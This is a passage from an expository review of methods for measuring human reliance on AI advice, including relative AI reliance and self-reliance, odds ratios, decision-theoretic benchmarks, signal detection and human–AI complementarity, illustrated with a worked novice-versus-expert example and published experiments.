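Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, describe the same behavior as *technology dominance*, the influence that an AI system can exert on human decisions. They distinguish a harmful part, automation bias, from a beneficial part, algorithm appreciation. They name each of the eight outcomes, including those in which the person and the AI agree from the start. For example, detrimental reliance is when both are wrong and the person stays wrong. Only 2 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use this approach.

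Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, express the two tendencies as odds ratios. For automation bias, they compare the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it:

**automation bias = [given up ÷ (all questions − given up)] ÷ [kept ÷ (all questions − kept)]**

The novice gave up 12 such answers and kept 36, out of 400 questions. The value is therefore (12/388) ÷ (36/364), or about 0.31. A value above 1 would mean that the novice gave up right answers more often than they kept them. The matching measure for stubbornness, *self-anchoring bias*, compares refusing right advice with accepting it. The novice did each 64 times, so the value is 1.

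Casolin and colleagues consider these measures equivalent to RAIR and RSR, and chose the ratios because they are easier to interpret. An odds ratio of 1 always corresponds to an RAIR or RSR of 0.5, but other values match only approximately because the odds ratio also depends on the total number of questions. If the novice had answered only the 48 questions on which the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer, automation bias would fall from 0.31 to 0.11, while the RSR would stay at 0.75. Two people who handle disagreement identically can therefore get different scores because the AI agreed with one of them more often. This makes it harder to compare experts with novices, who are likely to agree with the AI at different rates.

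Using every question doesn't seem to make the estimate more precise, though Campagner and colleagues expect it to because the sample is larger. The other 352 questions contain no information about what the novice does when the AI contradicts a right answer. The estimate still depends on 12 answers given up and 36 kept, so a thousand more questions on which the novice and the AI agreed would add almost nothing to its precision.

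The odds ratios can reveal very lopsided behavior. Campagner and colleagues applied them to four medical experiments. In one, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans. The radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Automation bias was 0.02 and self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so the radiologists almost never gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one, but they also refused most of the AI's corrections when they were wrong. In another experiment, seven orthopedists read spinal X-rays. Both values were about 0.2, so the orthopedists mostly accepted right advice and resisted wrong advice.

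Campagner and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance also uses confidence to score cases where the person and the AI initially agree. A shared right answer counts in the person's favor if confidence rises after the AI confirms it, and a shared wrong answer counts if confidence falls. This could capture a real benefit, since a doctor who is surer of a right diagnosis may act on it sooner. But it makes the score depend heavily on confidence. The novice's 64 accepted corrections and 36 defended answers give a score of 25%. If the novice had also become more confident on all 192 shared right answers, the score would be 73%, even with every answer unchanged. Most people probably become more confident when someone agrees with them, whether or not both are right, so much of the increase in the score would have nothing to do with judgment.

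### The appropriate reliance ratio

Some researchers who study language models reduce the pair to one number. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice:

**appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)**

For the novice this is 0.50 ÷ 0.25, or 2. A value of 1 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often.

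Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone and then saw written advice from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong at random. On the logic questions, the ratio was 1.17 for ordinary advice and 1.62 when the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, the only significant improvement (p = .04). Highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was high gave 1.35, but the ratio alone doesn't show that people accepted less wrong advice (38% instead of 56%) and also seem to have accepted less right advice (52% instead of 66%, a difference that was not significant).

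The ratio also tends to favor people who rarely switch. Someone who accepts 2% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice gets a ratio of 2, the same as the novice, while ignoring nearly all of the AI's advice. The ratio is undefined for someone who accepts no wrong advice, because the denominator is zero.

The bean estimates show the same tendency. When answers are numbers, researchers have to decide how far a person must move toward the advice before it counts as reliance. For people who saw ordinary advice, Bo and colleagues get a ratio of 1.07 if any movement counts, 1.32 if people must move more than halfway, and 1.45 if they must adopt the advice almost completely. The same estimates give different ratios because the stricter definitions count fewer people as relying on the AI.

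### Shared errors and more than two answers

On yes/no questions, neither RAIR nor RSR includes the cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong. This is a loss for research on explanations, because a participant can make excellent use of the AI's reasons by noticing a faulty step and realizing that the answer they shared with the AI must be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept that such cases matter for overall performance, but they treat them as collaboration instead of reliance. The invented novice corrects none of the 32 shared errors. Correcting 10 of them would have raised accuracy by 2.5 points and left both ratios unchanged.

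The ratios also classify AI advice only by whether the answer is correct. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that records whether the explanation is correct too. This lets researchers distinguish people who were misled by a wrong answer from people who rejected a correct answer because its explanation was wrong.

When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues' definitions exclude these cases from both ratios. Bo and colleagues, whose logic questions had five options, include them in RSR. They credit people for keeping their own wrong answer and count switching to the AI's wrong answer as overreliance. They argue that the advice couldn't have improved the result and that people learn more by working through the problem themselves.

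Bo and colleagues' RSR also counts people who kept a wrong first answer. Participants' first answers to the logic questions were right only 36% of the time, so much of the self-reliance they recorded was probably people keeping wrong answers. Their RSR of 0.44 for ordinary advice therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.72 in the hotel-review experiment, where everyone who counted as self-reliant had started with the right answer.

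## Separating good judgment from a general tendency to follow

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both grade a decision by its outcome. Following right advice counts as a success and following wrong advice as a failure, regardless of what the person knew at the time. But a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then has an unlucky outcome. They also imagine two identical loan applications where the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. A loan officer who followed the advice both times gets credit for one decision and blame for the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases.

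### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Fok and Weld call this kind of grading *outcome-graded reliance*. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, in which following the AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should defer, even on the one question in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong, but outcome grading counts deferring on that question as overreliance.

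The objection is weaker for averages than for single decisions, since good and bad luck partly cancel out over many questions. But even good judgment can't catch an AI's random errors, so we can't tell from the novice's RSR of 0.75 how many of the 12 abandoned answers a careful reader would have kept.

The right strategy depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only how accurate they and the AI have been in the past should always defer to the more accurate one, and so can never beat it. Someone who also knows the details of the case can do better. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. It also helps to know which errors the AI tends to make. If it rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think an explanation seldom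 improves on these strategies unless it lets the person verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

They also show that equally good reliance can produce very different accuracy. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let them tell exactly when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise work alone. Avery, who is right 80% of the time unaided, reaches 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%). Blake, who is right 50% of the time unaided, reaches 55%.

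### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues define a good strategy in terms that can be calculated. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees each question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers knowing how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on questions of that kind.

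Suppose also that the 176 questions on which the invented novice and the AI disagree come in two recognizable kinds. On 114 routine questions, the AI is right 108 times and the novice 6 times. On 62 unusual ones, the AI is right 20 times and the novice 42 times. The totals are still 128 for the AI and 48 for the novice.

The *reliance level* is the switch fraction under another name, 43% for the novice.

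The *rational baseline* is the best accuracy a person can get by either always following the AI or always relying on their own judgment. Here it is 80%, the AI's accuracy, because the novice alone gets 60%.

The *rational benchmark* is the accuracy of the rational decision-maker, who chooses question by question, following the AI on the routine questions and keeping the novice's answers on the unusual ones. This resolves 150 disagreements correctly. Adding the 192 questions that the novice and the AI both got right gives 342 of 400, or 85.5%. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 114 of 176 disagreements (65%), and Guo and colleagues call this rate the *appropriate reliance level*. Someone who follows the AI less often than this underrelies, as the novice does, and someone who follows it more often overrelies.

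The *value of rational complementation* is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 5.5 points. It is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers instead of using the better set throughout.

To find out why a real person falls short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as that person did. Limited to 76 switches, they would use them all on routine questions. They would get 72 of those right, along with 2 of the 38 routine questions on which they kept the novice's answer and 42 of the unusual ones, bringing their total to 308, or 77%.

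*Reliance loss* is the drop from the benchmark to this figure, and comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. For the novice, it is 8.5 points. *Discrimination loss* is the further drop to the person's actual accuracy, and comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. The novice scored 73%, so this loss is 4 points. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of complementation, which gives ratios of about 1.5 and 0.7. The ratios add up to more than 1 because the novice did worse than the baseline.

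Measuring how much accuracy, or other task payoff, people lose when they depart from the ideal level of reliance keeps harmless departures from looking serious. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance gives the same poor result, so someone far from the "appropriate" level loses nothing.

Highlighting part of the question can't change what a rational decision-maker does, because they already extract everything useful from the question and the AI's answer. Its only possible benefit is to help real people come closer to that benchmark. A written explanation could also raise the benchmark if it brings in a fact from outside the question.

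### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have scored higher than every group did. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score, so the participants' own answers could add almost nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

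They also found that people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had less discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, and about the same reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI's judgment was better than their own. This is a little puzzling, because the figure was the same for every review and so couldn't show which predictions were doubtful. Perhaps it led people to keep their own answer only when they felt sure of it.

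In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people were. People with AI advice scored higher than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations didn't improve scores further. They suspected that explanations had caused overreliance, since people who saw them did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

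The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, which means they followed the AI about as often as they should have, but on the wrong questions. A warning against trusting the AI too much would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

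In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after giving their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

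In the same experiment, people with AI advice outperformed unaided people when stating a probability of rearrest, but did about as well as them when giving a yes/no prediction. Advice can apparently improve someone's probability estimate without changing their yes/no prediction.

### What could a rational person have known?

The hardest part of the method is estimating what a rational person could infer from each case. This is easy in the novice's example, which has only two kinds of question, but a hotel review or an X-ray is practically unique. Researchers therefore have to decide which cases are similar before they can count how often the AI was right on them.

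Guo and colleagues set an upper and a lower bound on the answer. For the upper bound, they treat every case as its own kind, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows how each one turned out. For the lower bound, they use an algorithm to group similar cases and assume the decision-maker knows only how often each party is right within each group. Using too few groups hides useful distinctions, but using too many lets the decision-maker exploit coincidences in the data, so the researchers check the groups on cases they held back.

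The choice makes a large difference to the novice's results.

| What a rational person can infer about each disagreement | Rational benchmark | Best accuracy with 76 switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the AI is right in 73% of them | 80% | 68.6% | 11.4 points | −4.4 points |
| Whether the question is routine or unusual | 85.5% | 77% | 8.5 points | 4 points |
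| Which answer is right | 92% | 79% | 13 points | 6 points |

The negative figure in the top row means that the novice, at 73%, chose better than a rational person who could not tell one disagreement from another. The novice must therefore have got some useful information from the questions, so the assumption in that row is too pessimistic. The assumption in the bottom row is too optimistic because it treats every wrong choice as avoidable, and the objection to outcome grading applies again.

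Guo and colleagues based their main reanalysis on the upper bound, then repeated it with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions. The upper bound is easier to defend for logic questions, where careful reasoning leads to the answer, than for rearrests, which depend partly on events that nobody could foresee.

A later paper by Guo, Wu and colleagues, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (2025), replaces the groups with a predictive model. They train the model to estimate the probability of each outcome from the information available when the person decided, and use the best decision under those probabilities as the standard. The model has to predict well on new cases, and its probabilities have to be accurate, or the "rational" person will be overconfident.

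Researchers also have to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. In an example from the same paper, a person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. A rational person therefore takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Taking it when the chance is 40% is the right decision even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a doctor can be right to order a test after an AI warning that is probably wrong, even if the warning does turn out to be wrong.

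Finally, the method needs the person's own answer and assumes that they considered the AI's. It works for choices between two answers and doesn't cover numerical estimates. Discrimination loss has two possible causes, because people can misjudge either when the AI is likely to be right or when they themselves are.

### Sensitivity and bias

*Signal detection theory* is a simpler way to separate judgment from willingness to follow. Psychologists use it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where someone can score many hits just by always saying "yes". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people detect an AI's errors.

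Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to disagreements between a person and an AI. Switching to correct advice is a *hit*, so the hit rate is RAIR. Switching to wrong advice is a *false alarm*, so the false alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

The theory supposes that each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person switches whenever the advice passes some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average right advice and the average wrong advice, in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold:

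**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 25% becomes −0.67. The novice's rates of 0.50 and 0.25 give a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about 0.34. A d′ of 0 would mean the novice couldn't tell right advice from wrong. c is positive when someone is reluctant to switch and negative when they switch readily.

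Sensitivity (d′) rates people who rarely switch less favorably than the appropriate reliance ratio does. Someone who accepts 2% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice has a d′ of only 0.27.

It also clarifies two experiments in which an explanation raised RAIR by 9.3 points. The values below are approximate because they come from the published group averages.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
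|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice alone | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.5% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Birds, advice alone | 41.1% | 11.2% | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Birds, with marked similar pictures | 50.4% | 27.3% | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Both explanations made people more willing to switch. Sensitivity rose from near zero in the hotel-review experiment and fell by more than a third in the bird experiment, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure of either change.

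In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, rose from 0.31 with the sparsest display to 0.38 with the fullest, though it partly reflects people's own knowledge of cars. The criterion c, which is lower when people are more inclined to follow advice, fell from −0.31 to −0.56, so most of the change was in what Schoeffer and colleagues call the quantity of reliance.

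In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time on average, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. They were therefore worse than the novice at telling right advice from wrong, and more reluctant to take advice in general.

Which of these faults matters more depends on the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have gained a lot just by taking more advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's bias was already close to neutral on this task, so only better discrimination would have helped much.

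Berger and colleagues expected explanations to increase people's sensitivity and their readiness to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either. Their evidence is indirect because, in 15 of the 16 conditions with explanations, they had no first answers from the people who saw the explanations, so they inferred how often those people switched by comparing them with a separate group.

Other researchers use the same formulas to answer a different question, so their values aren't comparable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A hit meant detecting a real theme, whatever the AI had recommended. Recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy. But they lowered the threshold of evidence people needed before saying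 that a theme was present, by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with an added explanation.

People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that a recommendation shifts experts' thresholds as much as novices'. Their result doesn't quite establish this, because people with similar thresholds could still differ in how far a recommendation moves their threshold. The participants were also lay people with varying knowledge, not professionals.

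Signal detection doesn't fully answer the objection to outcome grading either, because researchers still sort hits from false alarms by whether the advice was right. A low d′ can mean that the person judged poorly or that nobody could have told right advice from wrong on that task. In the example with routine and unusual questions, the rational decision-maker would have a d′ of about 2.2, which is a fairer standard for the novice's 0.67 than perfection.

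The novice's d′ is also imprecise, because the false alarm rate depends on only 48 questions. The standard error of d′ is about 0.23, so the data are compatible with values from roughly 0.2 to 1.1. With 16 questions instead of 400, an individual's d′ would be almost meaningless. If someone accepts all or none of the right advice, or all or none of the wrong advice, the formula gives no finite value, and researchers have to adjust the rates before using it.

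### Splitting the novice's gain

The novice's 13-point accuracy gain can be separated in the same way. Switching at random in 43.2% of disagreements, the same rate as the novice, would add about 8.6 points. It would bring in about 55 of the AI's useful corrections and lose about 21 right answers, while the novice gained 64 and lost 12. The other 4.4 points came from the novice's choice of when to follow the AI.

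This split is an illustration, not Guo and colleagues' own measure. They start from the best possible result and measure what the person lost, whereas the split starts from the person's unaided accuracy and shows where the gain came from. The two coincide in the top row of the table of benchmarks, where a rational person can't tell one disagreement from another. That person's accuracy of 68.6% is the novice's 60% plus the 8.6 points from random switching.

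The 4.4 points depend on how often the novice switches as well as on skill. Someone who always follows the AI gains nothing from choosing well, but would still reach 80%, because the AI is right in 128 of the 176 disagreements.

Signal detection theory can estimate how much the novice could gain without becoming a better judge of advice. If d′ stays at 0.67, a novice using the best threshold would accept about 96% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice, for an accuracy of 80.4%. This is hardly better than not using the novice's judgment. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 86%.

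## Complementarity with the human alone and the AI alone

The novice is right on 60% of the questions alone and 73% with AI advice, so the advice improved the novice's answers. *Complementarity* is a stricter standard that requires the person with AI advice to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The novice with advice does not meet it, because the AI alone is right on 80%.

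When the two disagreed, the novice kept 36 right answers where the AI was wrong but rejected 64 of the AI's 128 corrections, and so finished 28 questions behind the AI. To overtake the AI without resisting wrong advice any better, the novice would have had to accept at least 93 of the corrections (73%).

### Where the stricter standard came from

Complementarity became a common standard after Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined experiments reported as showing that explanations make people more accurate. Wherever they could compare the figures, the AI alone had done better than the people it advised. One example was Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews. In another experiment, people estimating house prices cut their average error from $331,000 to $232,000, but the model's own average error was $200,000. When the AI is that much better,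 an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to copy the AI.

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Besides answering the logic questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed, participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. They learned after each answer whether it was right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying an AI that was right on 84%. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Every group with AI help achieved complementarity on all three tasks, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly over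 showing the answer and confidence alone, so complementarity is not evidence that the explanations had any effect.

Schemmer and colleagues used complementarity as a pass-or-fail test of appropriate reliance. Reliance is appropriate if accuracy with AI advice exceeds both the human's accuracy alone and the AI's, and inappropriate otherwise. They concluded that participants in their hotel-review experiment failed the test because accuracy with advice did not differ significantly from people's accuracy alone. But the group that saw highlighted words scored 56.30%, compared with 53.85% alone and 50% for the AI, so it passes the test as written and fails only if the difference must also be statistically significant. The same averages might have met that requirement with more participants.

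### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

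| Who was better alone | Results | People with AI against people alone | People with AI against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| The AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| The human | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The two figures in the bottom row differ only because they come from separate statistical models of the same comparison. The overall −0.23 reflects the mix of experiments, since the AI alone outperformed the human alone in two thirds of the results. The results also varied far more than chance would produce.

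Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for each of three tasks, and they compare two of those tasks, on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, above both people alone and the AI alone.

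Better judgment may partly explain the pattern, but some of it would appear anyway. A person who ignores all advice matches the better of the two when the person is stronger and falls short when the AI is stronger. People tend to keep their own answers, so they will usually look worse on this measure when the AI is stronger, even if they judge its advice equally well in both cases.

Explanations made no significant difference to how the human and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. The average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. These averages come from different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test how factors such as explanations and expertise interact. If explanations helped novices and misled experts, the two effects could cancel out in these averages.

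Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the estimates. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

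In the newer data, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.002), but the paper reports no such advantage over the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Explanations could produce this pattern by persuading people to follow the AI more often. Where the AI is more accurate, this would raise a person's accuracy toward the AI's but not above it. However, the analysis is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways.

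Explanations may also need feedback to be useful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each question. Compared with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, the average effect was +0.30 when participants got both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. The positive figure comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no effect. None of the experiments varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although the direction of the gap held when the researchers adjusted for each of the original meta-analysis's other factors in turn. Feedback is evidently not enough to make explanations useful, since Bansal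 and colleagues' participants had it on every question and still gained nothing from explanations.

### The room for complementarity

A person whose final answer is always either their own first answer or the AI's will be wrong whenever both are wrong. On yes/no questions, these shared errors therefore limit accuracy. The novice and the AI are both wrong on 32 of the 400 questions, so the maximum accuracy is 92%, which is 12 percentage points above the AI's 80%. This possible gain always equals the share of questions that only the weaker party gets right, because the weaker party can correct the stronger one only on those questions.

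The same two accuracies can leave very different amounts of room, depending on how far the errors overlap.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions only the novice gets right | Ceiling | Room above the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80% | None |
| 32 | 48 | 92% | 12 points |
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 20 points |

In the top row, the novice can't beat the AI no matter how well they judge its advice. Bansal and colleagues suspect something similar happened in earlier experiments, where the AI was so much better than the participants that the participants probably made most of the AI's mistakes too.

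People often fail to improve on the AI even when there is plenty of room to do so. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled for *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right in 77% of cases and only the person was right in another 13%, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 90% accuracy. But people rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases and kept a correct answer against wrong advice in about 10%, which left their accuracy about 3.5 points below the AI's.

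Berger and colleagues also tested a way of combining people and AI without giving advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This was 4.45 points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, while people given the same advice directly accepted it 34% of the time. The method did worse when the AI was wrong, and it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of the improvement may come from having another person's judgment.

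The ceiling holds only if people choose between the two answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person and an AI can exchange information and settle on an answer that neither gave at first. For numerical estimates, that answer could simply be the average of the two. On a yes/no question, they would have to correct an error they shared.

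*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) looks for this kind of benefit in people who worked with language models. It separates problems the AI could solve alone from those it couldn't, because improvement on the latter can't come from copying a right answer. The paper concludes that copying alone does not explain its results, and credits people's skill at getting useful information from the AI and checking for errors.

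### Group averages and individuals

A group can achieve complementarity on average even if nobody in it does. Suppose one person is right 50% of the time alone, another 90%, and the AI 80%. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 80% and 90%. Their average of 85% beats both the AI and their unaided average of 70%, but neither person beats both the AI and their own unaided score. This is especially likely in samples that mix novices and experts.

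Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, examined the problem in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each ran a simulated shop, deciding every period how much stock to order to meet demand without paying to store too much. They played up to three games, each with a different kind of help. In one, they saw a standard formula's recommended order, and in another, a language model's recommendation and its reasoning.

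On a scale of normalized profit, participants averaged 0.466 with the formula and 0.534 with the language model, which scored 0.482 by itself. Participants with the model's advice beat the model alone, the better of the two benchmarks, by about 10%. The "human alone" still had the formula's help, so the result concerns adding a language model to an existing tool. Part of the gain came from participants noticing things the model missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, and the model sometimes kept counting them as stock in transit, while participants ordered more.

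Nobody played the same game both with and without the model's advice, so Baek and colleagues couldn't observe any individual's gain, but they could estimate the smallest share of people who must have gained. Each person's benchmark is the better of their own score without the model and the model's score. Suppose that 70% of people have benchmarks of 0.5 or below, but only 30% score that low with the model's advice. Then at least 40% must have a benchmark of 0.5 or below and score above 0.5 with the advice. Baek and colleagues looked for the score at which this gap was widest and got minimum shares of 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games.

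These figures are less reliable than they look because each combination of game and help had only about 21 participants. The widest gap between two groups can never be negative, and with groups this small it is usually above zero by chance. The confidence intervals exclude zero in all three games, but that is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary average. The average individual gain was clearly positive in one game, uncertain in another, and slightly negative in the third, where the estimated minimum was 30%. Some participants may have gained in that game while others lost.

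Two-stage experiments can check individuals directly, but on a set of 16 questions, some people will beat both themselves and the AI through luck.

### How the choice of questions sets the AI benchmark

The AI's accuracy in an experiment depends on which questions the researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues showed reviews on which their model was right only half the time, instead of its usual 86%, which lowered the AI's benchmark.

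If the group with highlighted words had judged typical reviews, responding to right and wrong advice as it did in the experiment and making errors independent of the AI's, its accuracy would have risen from about 54% to 67%. That gain is much larger than the 2.45 points in the experiment, but the group would still have been 19 points less accurate than the AI.

The novice's result can change in the same way. Suppose a researcher keeps all 80 questions the AI gets wrong and a representative quarter of the 320 it gets right. The novice gives the same answers as before, so RAIR stays at 0.50 and RSR at 0.75.

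| | All 400 questions | The 160 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 60% | 60% |
| AI alone | 80% | 50% |
| Novice with advice | 73% | 62.5% |
| Ceiling | 92% | 80% |
| Complementarity | No | Yes |

On the selected questions, the advice helps the novice much less, but the novice now achieves complementarity. In a real experiment, people might notice that the AI was often wrong and follow it less, especially if they got feedback.

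Other experiments also set the benchmark by design. Mishra and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 75%, and all four of their groups scored below it, the best by 8 percentage points. These choices also affect meta-analyses, where the human can be classed as the stronger party in an experiment because the researchers picked questions that the AI often got wrong. To learn whether people would improve on an AI in practice, researchers need to use roughly the mix of questions that occurs in practice or reweight their results to match it.

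### Complementarity as a standard

The main argument for complementarity is practical. If the AI alone would be more accurate, adding a person takes time and makes the answers worse, so Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would use the combination only if it adds something. The standard is also hard to meet by persuasion alone, because an explanation that makes everyone copy the AI can at best make them as accurate as the AI.

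That argument holds only if the AI could do the job alone. Fok and Weld ask whether a superhuman AI should operate independently, but in many settings the law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that beating the human alone is then a useful measure. If a doctor has to make the diagnosis, the hospital must choose between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, and an improvement from 60% to 73% matters even if the AI would have scored 80%. A person may also be worth keeping because they would catch a few very serious errors, which a simple accuracy score counts the same as any others.

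Ferrario and colleagues object to treating complementarity as the only standard, even where automation is possible. It is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An overall gain can hide worse results for some groups of patients. Achieving complementarity also doesn't show how large the improvement was or how much time and effort it took. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so it can't guide a decision as someone makes it. Ferrario and colleagues would keep it as one piece of evidence about how reliable a person and an AI have been together on a given task.

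Testing only whether a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone is too coarse for research on explanations. Suppose a novice scores 66% when shown only the AI's answer and 73% when an explanation is added, while the AI scores higher than 73% on its own. The explanation adds 7 points, but the novice fails the test both times. An expert who scores higher unaided could pass with the same AI without being any better at judging its advice.

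## How unequal baseline accuracy creates or hides differences between experts and novices

Now suppose an expert answers the same 400 questions with the same AI. Alone, the expert gets 340 right (a baseline accuracy of 85%). The expert's errors, like the novice's, are independent of the AI's, so the expert and the AI are both right on 272 questions, only the AI is right on 48, only the expert on 68, and neither on 12.

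Suppose also that the expert responds to advice at the same rates as the novice. The expert accepts 24 of the AI's 48 useful corrections, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 0.50, and keeps 51 of the 68 right answers that the AI contradicts, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.75. Sensitivity and bias are also the same for both, since they depend only on these two rates. On the other measures, the two still look like very different users of AI.

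| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy with advice | 73% | 86.75% |
| Accuracy gain | 13 points | 1.75 points |
| Switch fraction | 43% | 35% |
| Agreement fraction | 75% | 81% |
| Final-answer overreliance | 55% | 36% |
| Final-answer underreliance | 20% | 7.5% |
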